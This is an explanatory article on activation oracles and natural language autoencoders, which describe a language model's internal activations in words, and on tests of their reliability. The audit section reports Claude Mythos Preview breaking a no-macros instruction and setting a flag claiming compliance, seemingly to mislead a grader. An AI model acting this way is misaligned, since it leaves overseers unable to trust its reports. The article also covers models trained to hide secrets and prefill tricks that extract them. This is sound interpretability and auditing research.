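# Testing the reliability of models that describe neural activations in words

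## How a model is made to describe activations in words

An activation reader is a model or method that describes the internal state of a language model in ordinary sentences. A language model takes in text and produces text, and in between it does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers who run a model can copy out all of these numbers, but a person can't tell what a list of several thousand means by looking at it. Since about 2024, several groups have therefore fed the numbers from one model (the target model) into another, usually a copy of the first, which then describes in plain English what they contain. The second model produces fluent text whether or not the description is right, so anyone who relies on it first needs a way to test it.

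### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model used in much of the research on activation readers, has 36 layers. At each layer and position, the model combines information from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the vector at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

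An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Because every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, the activation at a full stop can also encode the language of the passage, its tone, and sometimes a word that the model will write a line later. The vector has a direction and a length. The length of a vector h, written |h|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

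Researchers could already extract some of this content with simpler tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as positive sentiment. A sparse autoencoder breaks the vector into a weighted sum of entries from a fixed, learned dictionary. Neither produces a sentence, and a probe can only detect what its designer thought to look for.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had the target model translate its own activations into words without any extra training. They ran the model on a source text and recorded one activation. They then wrote a second prompt, such as a few demonstrations of a word repeating itself followed by a question mark. They ran the model on this prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced the vector at the question mark with the recorded one, and let the model complete the pattern. For the last token of "Alexander the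 Great", the output changed from layer to layer, from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander himself. The method takes little compute, but the model was never trained to process a vector taken from one layer and text and inserted into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this mismatch as a built-in weakness of the approach and fine-tuning as the remedy.

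### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model, normally a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to answer open-ended questions about activations inserted into its own layers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built the version that several later studies reuse.

1. The experimenter runs the target model on a text, say a film review, and records the activations at one or more token positions of one layer.
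2. The experimenter writes a prompt for the oracle. The prompt begins with the number of that layer, continues with one placeholder token for each recorded vector (Karvonen and colleagues used a plain question mark) and ends with a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive.
3. The oracle starts to process the prompt. After its second layer, the software adds each recorded vector to the oracle's residual stream at the matching placeholder.
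4. The remaining layers do their work as usual, and the oracle generates an answer token by token.

The oracle's prompt does not include the review, so anything the oracle gets right about this particular review that it couldn't infer from the question must come from the vectors at the placeholders.

The addition in the third step follows a norm-matched formula:

r' = r + s · |r| · h/|h|

Here h is the activation recorded from the target model, r is the oracle's own residual-stream vector at the placeholder, r' is the vector that replaces it, and s sets the strength of the injection. Dividing h by its length and multiplying by |r| gives it the same length as r without changing its direction. Karvonen and colleagues used s = 1. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried stronger settings and found that doubling the strength helped slightly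 overall, and rather more on their test for invented details, where the score rose from 79% to 85%.

This operation keeps only the direction of h. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5 and h/|h| is (0.6, 0.8), so with |r| = 10 and s = 1 the formula adds (6, 8). It adds the same (6, 8) for (30, 40), a vector ten times as long. The design is meant to let the oracle take activations from different layers, which differ in length, without a new adjustment each time. But it discards anything that the target model encodes in the length. The loss matters most when experimenters subtract the activations of an original model from those of a fine-tuned one and give the oracle the difference, as Karvonen and colleagues did in one of their experiments. The oracle then receives a negligible difference at the same strength as a very large one, or as a vector of random numbers.

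Implementations vary, and a result for one need not hold for another. Karvonen and colleagues added the injected vector to the existing one because replacing it made vector lengths explode during training, by a factor of 100,000 when they injected after the second layer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, they did replace the vector, but they injected after the first layer and scaled the new vector by a constant. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies a newer method to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B, patching the activations from every layer of the target model into the corresponding layers of the oracle.

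### What the oracle learns from

Before training, the copy has no particular skill at interpreting inserted vectors. Karvonen and colleagues gave it about one million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of nearby tokens | 600,000 | Which tokens came before, or after, this? | The text itself |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
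| Questions about a system prompt (LatentQA) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A model with access to the system prompt |

LatentQA is the oldest part of the mix. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced it in 2024, both as a name for the task of answering questions about activations and as a dataset of question-answer pairs. Each conversation in the dataset starts with an instruction that gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The experimenter records activations from the conversation, sometimes from a part that leaves the instruction out, and trains the oracle to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. The right answers come from the instruction. Supervised training needs cases like this, where the content follows from something the experimenter put there, because nobody has a list of what an activation contains.

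Bauer and colleagues argue that this dataset teaches an oracle to guess, because many of its questions concern details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not hold. They built a replacement from the target model's written reasoning. A second language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the later part that could plausibly be answered from the activations of the earlier part, but not easily from its text. Changing only the dataset raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change they tried.

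Most of the training mix is prediction of nearby tokens, because this task needs no labels and works with any text. Half the examples give the oracle a single activation and half give it a run of neighbouring ones, and it has to produce the words just before or just after. This teaches the oracle to turn vectors into words. It also trains the skill behind text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the concern that an activation reader may simply reconstruct the nearby text and reason from that.

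The procedure takes little compute by the standards of the field. Karvonen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and the oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one graphics processor. They always recorded the training activations from the original model and then applied the oracle to fine-tuned versions of it, so most of the interesting uses fall outside the oracle's training data.

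### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, but an investigator does not always know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a question nor known right answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor receives only that description and computes a vector from it. If this vector is close to the original activation, the description must have contained enough information to reconstruct the activation approximately.

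That closeness is the whole reward. Writing ĥ for the rebuilt vector, training reduces the average of |h − ĥ|² over a large collection of activations, all scaled to length one, so here too only the direction counts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it samples several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

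FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one 1. Their finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variance that the descriptions do not capture.

This reward does not require the text to make sense. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never been trained with an activation inserted into its input. Some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. They therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 is instructed to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor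 learns to produce the activations from the lists. This alone brings the reconstruction score to 0.3 or 0.4. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable language. When an NLA description reads like a report of someone's thoughts, that style comes partly from Claude's guesses about what thoughts would fit the text.

Later versions give the verbalizer more input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give it activations from 28 layers and a pooled summary of earlier positions. They use more layers because some information is clearer in early layers than in the single layer of the original design.

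### Why fluent output is no evidence of a correct reading

An activation reader is a language model. It could write grammatical, confident English before it received any activations, and it will still do so whatever vector is inserted. The quality of the prose therefore depends on the activation reader, and users can't learn anything about the target model from it.

A subtler problem is that the activation reader can make its own inferences. In its summary of the oracle work, Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user without combining them. An oracle trained to guess demographics might combine them and answer that the user is Irish. Even if the user is Irish, the answer would misdescribe the target model, which never made that inference. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give the same warning about Patchscopes, since the layers after the insertion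 point can add information that the vector did not contain.

None of the three training tasks, as Karvonen and colleagues describe them, includes cases where the right response is that the activation does not show the thing in question. They concede that their oracle is not trained to express uncertainty and often answers when its confidence is low. Users cannot tell when this happens because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, the answer is a plain sentence with no sign of certainty. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, so the activation may represent a concept that the oracle cannot express.

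Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that an NLA's description contains enough to identify the activation, in the way a nickname can identify a person and still be quite wrong as a description. On this view, the reconstruction score is not the built-in check on accuracy that it seems to be, because a bad description can still give a good reconstruction. The argument is sound as far as the reward goes. Whether verbalizers actually score well with wrong descriptions is an empirical question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some reassuring results. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only a little, so the two models do not seem to depend on a private code in the wording. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme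 with "rabbit", and the NLA description mentioned the rabbit a line in advance. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed on the mouse theme about half the time.

That experiment connects one theme in one description to the model's behaviour. It does not show that the description's other claims are true, and NLAs do make false claims about the text that the activation came from. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time, and counts a claim as faithful only if it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

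### Use in audits before release

Developers already consult such descriptions when they examine new models. Bazzani and Mossing call NLAs "commonly used in pre-deployment model audits", and the examples come from Anthropic, which also developed the method. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before any Russian word appeared, which led the team to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke an instruction not to use macros and set a flag stating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader, though its output never mentioned one. Bazzani and Mossing report similar findings about unmentioned graders from the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

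*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the descriptions indicated Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness. This rule magnifies errors, because one wrong description is enough to flag a transcript. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned an evaluation, and these errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that in everyday text, though they may be more common in text that resembles an exam. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate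 how strongly a model believes something. Anthropic also advises looking for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

Activation oracles appear more in research than in published audits. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a specially trained model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The experimenters ask with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

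### The four tests

Four tests measure how far a user can rely on an activation reader.

- Known-answer accuracy is the share of questions that the activation reader answers correctly about planted facts, which are things the experimenter trained or prompted into the target model.
- Prompt sensitivity is the change in the activation reader's measured performance when only the wording or format of the question changes.
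- Consistency is how often the activation reader gives the same answer about the same activation, across paraphrases or repeated samples.
- The null-input test supplies something that carries no information about the question, such as a random vector or an activation from unrelated text, and records the default answer that the activation reader gives anyway.

Prompt sensitivity is how much an oracle's overall score changes when its questions are reworded, while consistency depends on whether each individual answer stays the same. Suppose an oracle answers one yes/no question about each of 100 activations, under two wordings, and gets 70 right each time. Its accuracy is the same, so its prompt sensitivity is zero. But if the 30 errors under each wording are on entirely different questions, the oracle has changed its answer for 60 of the 100 activations.

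## Accuracy on planted facts

To measure known-answer accuracy, an experimenter plants a fact in the target model, keeps it out of the text that the activations come from, and asks the activation reader about it. Most published accuracy figures come from a few families of target models built for this purpose, and the figures depend heavily on how researchers planted the fact and scored the answers.

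### The secret-word task

The most common planted fact is a single word. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on 300 conversations modelled on the party game Taboo, in which the assistant gives hints about a word without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the training data or the prompts. In an earlier version of the task, from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the simulated user never guesses the word either. The model can learn to give coherent hints only by inferring the word that connects them, which is how the word gets into its weights.

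The training data also included attempts to extract the word, which the model learned to resist, and more than ten unrelated conversations for every one about the secret. The unrelated conversations are an important control because a model trained only on hints about gold may carry traces of gold in all its activations, whatever the topic. Cywiński and colleagues left them out in a first draft of their work, and methods based on activations did unrealistically well on the Taboo models.

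Karvonen and colleagues used 20 such models, each with its own word, to test their activation oracle.

1. The experimenter sends the target model a prompt that does not contain the word, such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?"
2. The experimenter records the target model's activations on this prompt at one layer.
3. The oracle receives the activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"
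4. The experimenter checks whether the oracle's answer matches the word, and repeats the procedure with other prompts and the other 19 models.

The prompts and questions are the same for all 20 models, so an oracle that received no activations would have identical input every time. Whatever it answered, it could be right for at most one word in 20, so chance accuracy is 5%.

A program can score the answers because the correct one is a single known word, but it needs a rule for long answers. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva count an answer as exact if it contains the word anywhere, so an oracle that listed ten guesses would pass if one of them was right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech count only the first of the 20 candidate words to appear in the answer, so later guesses don't matter. Bersia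 and Gaintseva also report a more lenient score, for which Claude Sonnet accepts close clues and associations. For oracles trained on the original model and tested on one group of Taboo models, the exact score was 94% and the lenient score was 99%. The gap was much wider for a weaker group of oracles, which scored 35% and 51%.

### Gender, hidden instructions and invented people

The second family of secret-keeping models holds a fact about the user. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 500 first-person questions, on topics such as health or lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. The model also learned to deny knowing the gender. The oracle has to answer "Male" or "Female", so scoring is trivial and chance is 50%. Karvonen and colleagues reached 97%, and 99.5% when they used only the last ten tokens of the prompt. The task can identify an oracle that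 doesn't work at all, but it is too easy to separate a good oracle from a better one, and it yields too few errors to study. Because there are only two possible answers, thousands of prompts amount to repeated measurements of the same two facts.

In the secret side constraint task, the planted fact is an instruction, such as to reply in Polish or in exactly three sentences. It appears in the prompt alongside an ordinary request and is written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The target model, a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, has learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. This is closer to a real audit, where the hidden information is seldom one word, but exact matching no longer works because an instruction can be phrased in many ways. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 shorten the oracle's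 conversational answer to a phrase, then scored it with the rubric of Cywiński and colleagues, in which GPT-4 grades how similar in meaning a guess is to the true instruction. A result of 59% on such a rubric is closer to an average grade than to the share of answers that were right, and errors by either GPT model can also affect it.

PersonaQA is a test dataset of facts about invented people. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* introduced it, and Karvonen and colleagues built their own version because the original is not public. They made up 100 people with six attributes each, such as a favourite food and a favourite board game, and shuffled the attributes so that a name gives no clue to them. For instance, "Ahmed Hassan" comes from Italy and likes jollof rice. They fine-tuned the target models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. At test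 time the prompt is only "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the oracle has to name his favourite food. Scoring uses string matching, with a list of accepted equivalents such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".

Scores on PersonaQA are low. The oracles for the open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, against about 5% for the same models without oracle training. Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so an oracle that gave one of those values for everyone would be right about 3 to 5% of the time. The trained oracles do better than that, but their low scores make it hard to compare one oracle with another. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though adding training data made no clear difference to its score.

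### Results against earlier methods

Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with white-box methods, which use a model's internal state, and with black-box methods, which use only its text. The logit lens was the strongest white-box competitor on two of the secret-keeping tasks. It applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which words that activation already makes likely.

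| Task | Chance | Oracle | Comparison | Main weakness of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 5% | 21% | 4%, best white-box method | Only one kind of fact |
| User's gender | 50% | 97% or more | Lower for every white-box method | Near the ceiling |
| Side constraint | Undefined | 59% | 52%, best white-box method | Needs a model as judge |
| PersonaQA, open models | A few per cent | About 14% | About 5%, untrained model | Near the floor |

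The oracle clearly did better on the secret word, but the tools weren't tested in the same way. The 4% comes from Cywiński and colleagues, who passed each tool's output to a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, which had one guess. Some of the failures may come from this small model. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. This procedure is fair, but it requires planted facts.

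The choice of tokens also had a large effect. On the secret-word task, an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts scored 4.4% when given the activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. On the other tasks, the whole prompt worked better. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which tokens to use.

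For the side constraint, the best method was prompting the model, without using its activations. Cywiński and colleagues started the assistant's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These methods revealed the instruction more than 90% of the time. They worked less well on the Taboo models, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word. Prompting is simpler than using an oracle, so it is still worth trying even when the oracle outperforms other white-box methods.

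Karvonen and colleagues added a fourth audit, in which the planted fact is the subject of harmful training data. They fine-tuned two models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, each mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat, to produce six target models. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on a harmless prompt, and an agent based on GPT-5 used the oracle's descriptions to infer the subject of the training. A grader scored the agent's hypothesis from 1 to 5. The oracle and an existing method for comparing models both averaged about 2, the score for naming the subject without noticing that anything was wrong with the advice. Higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models gave noticeably misaligned answers outside its subject.

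### Free text and forced choice

Torrielli and colleagues chose the secret-word task for the largest accuracy study so far, because it has exact answers and produces plenty of both successes and failures. They tested four oracles, two for models in the Qwen family and two for Gemma models. They compared five methods of assigning a confidence to an answer, one of which also changes the answers. Each oracle answered three versions of the question about activations from 100 prompts for each of 20 words, which makes 6,000 samples per method.

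In free text, the oracle writes its reply token by token. In forced choice, the experimenter supplies a list of candidates and computes how probable each one is as the oracle's answer. If p(w) is the probability that the oracle gives to the word w, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, then the forced-choice score of w is

P(w) = p(w) / (sum of p(v) over all candidates v)

and the candidate with the highest score counts as the answer. The oracle and the activations stay the same as before.

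| Oracle | Free text | Forced choice | Forced choice, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 52.6% |

Forced choice always returns one of the 20 words, so some of its answers are right by chance. The last column corrects for this with the usual formula, (A − c)/(1 − c), where A is the accuracy and c is chance, here 0.05. Forced choice still scores well above free text on every oracle, even though the free-text scores are not corrected.

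Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to surface form competition, a term Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary language models. The probabilities of all possible answers have to add up to one, so every plausible but useless answer takes some probability away from the right one. Suppose the right answer is "moon", and an oracle gives it 12%, with 30% for "secret", 20% for "password" and 4% for the other 19 candidates together. In free text, the oracle's most likely answer is "secret". In forced choice, "secret" and "password" are not on the list, so "moon" wins with 0.12/0.16, or 75%.

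The errors fit this explanation. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question, and on Qwen3.6-27B 14% of the answers were empty. When given a forced choice on these same samples, the oracles picked the right word 32 to 48% of the time. For three of the four oracles, these recovered answers account for nearly all of the gain in accuracy from forced choice. On Gemma-3-27B, they would have raised accuracy to about 61%, but it was actually 55%, so some answers that were correct in free text must have become wrong under forced choice.

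Free text therefore underestimates how much of the information reaches the oracle. It can also rank oracles incorrectly. Gemma-2-9B ranked last of the four in free text but second in forced choice, while Gemma-3-27B fell from first to third. Comparing these two in free text alone would mostly measure differences in how they phrase their answers.

Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor can write when they suspect one of a few known problems but not when they are looking for an unknown objective. With two options, the method only compares their scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, subtracts the oracle's raw score for "deployment" from its score for "evaluation". But one option will score highest even if the list omits the right answer, so a forced-choice result is only as good as the auditor's reasons for believing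 that the answer is on the list.

### Differences between words and layers

Accuracy varies widely among the 20 words, which the average doesn't show. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, Torrielli and colleagues report 83% accuracy on "moon" and 12% on "rock", taking the most frequent of twenty sampled answers each time. Planting only "moon", "snow" and "jump" would have given an accuracy of about 73%, and planting only "clock", "song" and "rock" about 15%.

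How hard a word is to identify varies between models. "Rock" was the hardest word for Qwen3-8B and, at 59%, one of the easiest for Gemma-3-27B, while the Gemma-2-9B oracle never named "wave" or "song". Each word has its own fine-tuned target model, so the differences could come from the word, from how well that model's training run went, or from the oracle.

The accuracy figure for Qwen3-8B has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points when the 20 words are treated as the independent units. Treating all 6,000 answers as independent would give about 0.6 points, but that is too small because 300 answers share each word. A difference of five points between two oracles tested on different words could therefore easily be chance, however many prompts the experimenter used. Testing more words would reduce the standard error far more than adding prompts.

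Accuracy depends on the layer as much as on the word. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6%, barely above chance, with activations from halfway through the model, and 41% with those from three quarters of the way through. The second figure varied with the test, and was 35% in a sweep with 100 samples per layer and 23% on the full set of 6,000, but the later layer was far better in every version. In the sweep, the oracle could name the secret word only from about layer 37 to layer 58 of 64, which explains the low accuracy at the halfway point, layer 32, just outside this range.

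No single depth works for all models. On Gemma-2-9B, the readable range ran from about a quarter to half of the model's depth, after which accuracy declined. On Gemma-3-27B, it covered most of the second half. Oracles train on activations from only three depths, and on Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B only one of the three fell inside the range. An experimenter who tests a single layer and gets a score near chance has therefore learned little about the oracle. Testing several layers on planted facts first avoids this problem. Ideally, the experimenter picks the layer using one set of words and reports accuracy on another, because picking the best of several scores inflates the result. Torrielli and colleagues used the same 20 words for both, but the effect is probably small because they had only three depths to choose from.

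### What a miss means

When an oracle fails to name a planted fact, the fault may not be the oracle's. There are three possible causes.

- The target model never learned the fact, so no method could find it.
- The target model learned the fact, but this particular activation does not contain it.
- The activation contains the fact, and the oracle does not put it into words.

Only the last is an error of the activation reader. Two further measurements help to separate them.

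The first is a behavioural check of whether the target model uses the fact when a task requires it. Cywiński and colleagues asked each Taboo model to choose any word and give hints about it. A model that had learned its secret word should choose that word. They asked the gender models questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depends on the user's gender. They compared each score with those of the original model, which had never learned the secret, both with and without the secret stated in the prompt.

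When Cywiński and colleagues gave the fine-tuned side-constraint model coded instructions that it had not met in training, it scored only about 50% for following them, against about 15% for the original model. If the model fails to decode an instruction, its activations can hardly contain the decoded meaning, so even a perfect oracle would miss it. Some of the gap between the oracle's 59% and a perfect score may therefore come from the target model. The 50% and 59% are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much.

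A low behavioural score also has more than one explanation. Cywiński and colleagues describe their models' scores as comparable to those of the original model when it is given the secret in plain text, so part of the shortfall may come from trouble following the instruction rather than decoding it. The success of the black-box tricks supports this, since a model that can write out the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time is clearly able to decode it. That success doesn't show, however, that the model decodes the instruction on a given prompt before it has written anything.

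This second cause of a miss probably affects the secret-word task too. A Taboo model that is told to reveal its word can refuse without retrieving it. Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason white-box methods did poorly on such prompts. They believe the secret was internally present in only a fraction of the responses. Bersia and Gaintseva recorded activations while their target models were giving hints, which the models can't do well without the word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B then named the word 93% of the time. Some of that success could come from the hints themselves, because a person who read them might also guess the word.

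To check whether an activation contains the fact, an experimenter can train a linear probe on activations of the same kind. The probe has a list of learned weights for each candidate word. It multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching weight, adds up the results, and outputs the word with the highest total. If the probe is accurate on activations it was not trained on, those activations contain the fact in a simple form.

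It is easy to misjudge whether test data is really held out. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on 20 fine-tuned models, four for each of five words, plus the original model. The probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the conversation had nothing to do with it. But activations from the same model appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise each model by some quirk of its fine-tuning, a limitation Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge. A stricter test would train the probe on three of the four models for each word and test it on the fourth.

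| Behavioural check | Held-out probe | Most likely cause of the oracle's miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The model never learned the fact |
| Passes | Fails | The fact is absent from this activation |
| Passes | Passes | The oracle did not put the fact into words |

The middle row is the least certain, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. PersonaQA seems to belong in that row. The fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people but only about 55% of yes/no questions, so they had learned the facts, at least in the open-question format. Karvonen and colleagues had too few examples of each attribute to train a probe, but probes on a related dataset reached only 25%. A model that has just processed "My name is Ahmed Hassan" need not retrieve his favourite food, so an oracle's 14% may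 be a larger share of the available information than it appears.

Good evidence also supports the third cause. Torrielli and colleagues found that in 44 to 64% of samples, depending on the oracle, none of twenty free-text answers named the secret word. When forced to choose from given options, the oracles still picked the secret word in about a quarter of those samples, five times the rate of chance. Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle's training can leave it unable to name particular words that a probe still detects inside it.

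Separating the causes of missed facts changes the accuracy figure that an experimenter should report. Suppose the target model has learned 80 of 100 planted facts, a held-out probe finds 50 of them in the recorded activations, and the oracle names 30 of those 50. The oracle's accuracy is 30% over all 100 planted facts and 60% over the 50 that the probe found. The first figure estimates how often the whole procedure would reveal a fact of this kind, and the second estimates how well the oracle reads facts that are present in the activations.

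## Telling a reading of the activation from a guess based on nearby text

An activation reader can answer correctly without detecting anything about the target model's internal state if the answer also follows from the text that the activation came from. In text inversion, the activation reader reconstructs the text near the activation and reasons from that text alone. An auditor who already has the transcript gains nothing from such an answer, because an ordinary language model could give the same answer from the transcript.

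*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that is solving a mathematics problem. The model mentions modular arithmetic, finishes the sentence, and is about to write "Wait" and change course. An auditor gives the oracle the activations from this point and asks what the model is uncertain about, and the oracle answers "modular arithmetic". The activations may represent that doubt, but the oracle could also have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" and taken the idea of uncertainty from the question. In that case, it would have given the same answer if the model had been about to correct a copying error. So even if the answer is right, it is no evidence that the oracle detected the doubt.

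### Why training encourages text inversion

In most examples in the standard training mix, the oracle has to predict tokens near the source tokens, which are the ones that supplied the activations. Karvonen and colleagues kept the two sets from overlapping, so the oracle can't succeed by naming the source tokens, but it can still succeed by recovering the words before them. Bauer and colleagues argue that predicting the next words of a web page has a similar weakness, because a good prediction mostly requires knowing the earlier text.

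The oracles do learn this skill. When Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle activations from a model's written reasoning, it predicted the preceding tokens with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 45%. A language model given only the text of the same segment scored 19.5%. For the following tokens, the scores were about 38% and 30%.

Training on nearby-token prediction seems to help these models, so removing it is not an obvious remedy. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples and found that the one with 60% nearby-token prediction did better on most of their tests than the one with none. Bauer and colleagues kept the task but replaced the web pages with the target model's own reasoning, which raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.274. A more practical response is to design tests in which text inversion doesn't lead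 to the right answer.

Designing them requires some care about what "beyond the text" means. A language model computes each activation from its input, so

h = f(x, θ)

where x is all the text up to that token and θ stands for the model's weights. Anyone with the full text and the weights can recompute h exactly. The activation therefore never holds information that the two together lack, though it may hold a conclusion that no one could easily reach by reading the text. To test for such conclusions, an experimenter has to keep the nearby text the same and change the activation some other way. There are three ways to do this: change the text further back, change the weights by fine-tuning, or add a vector directly to the activation.

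### A text-only model with the same question

The simplest control is to give an ordinary language model the text and the question, without any activations. If this model does as well as the activation reader, the test can't show that the activation reader has found anything beyond what can be inferred from the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues applied this control to an established benchmark in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting the model. The benchmark tests well-known facts. For example, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the activation reader has to name the currency. They tested one reader fine-tuned on LatentQA, an early form of activation oracle that receives the activations of every token in the text.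 With Llama-3.1-8B as both target model and reader, it averaged 64% over six kinds of question. Llama without this fine-tuning also averaged 64% when it received the text and the question. With Ministral-8B, the untuned model given the text scored higher than the activation reader, at 68% against 61%.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain these scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million short passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They used it to reconstruct the benchmark texts and had the ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstructions.

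| Question | Activation reader | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 42% |

The last two columns are almost identical, so the reconstructions lost very little that mattered for these questions. The activation reader did better on the two questions about athletes. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, which checked only the first 20 tokens for the answer and so penalised the ordinary model for long replies. Reconstructions from a single activation instead of a whole sequence were much less faithful, and matched the untrained Patchscopes method on only half of the questions.

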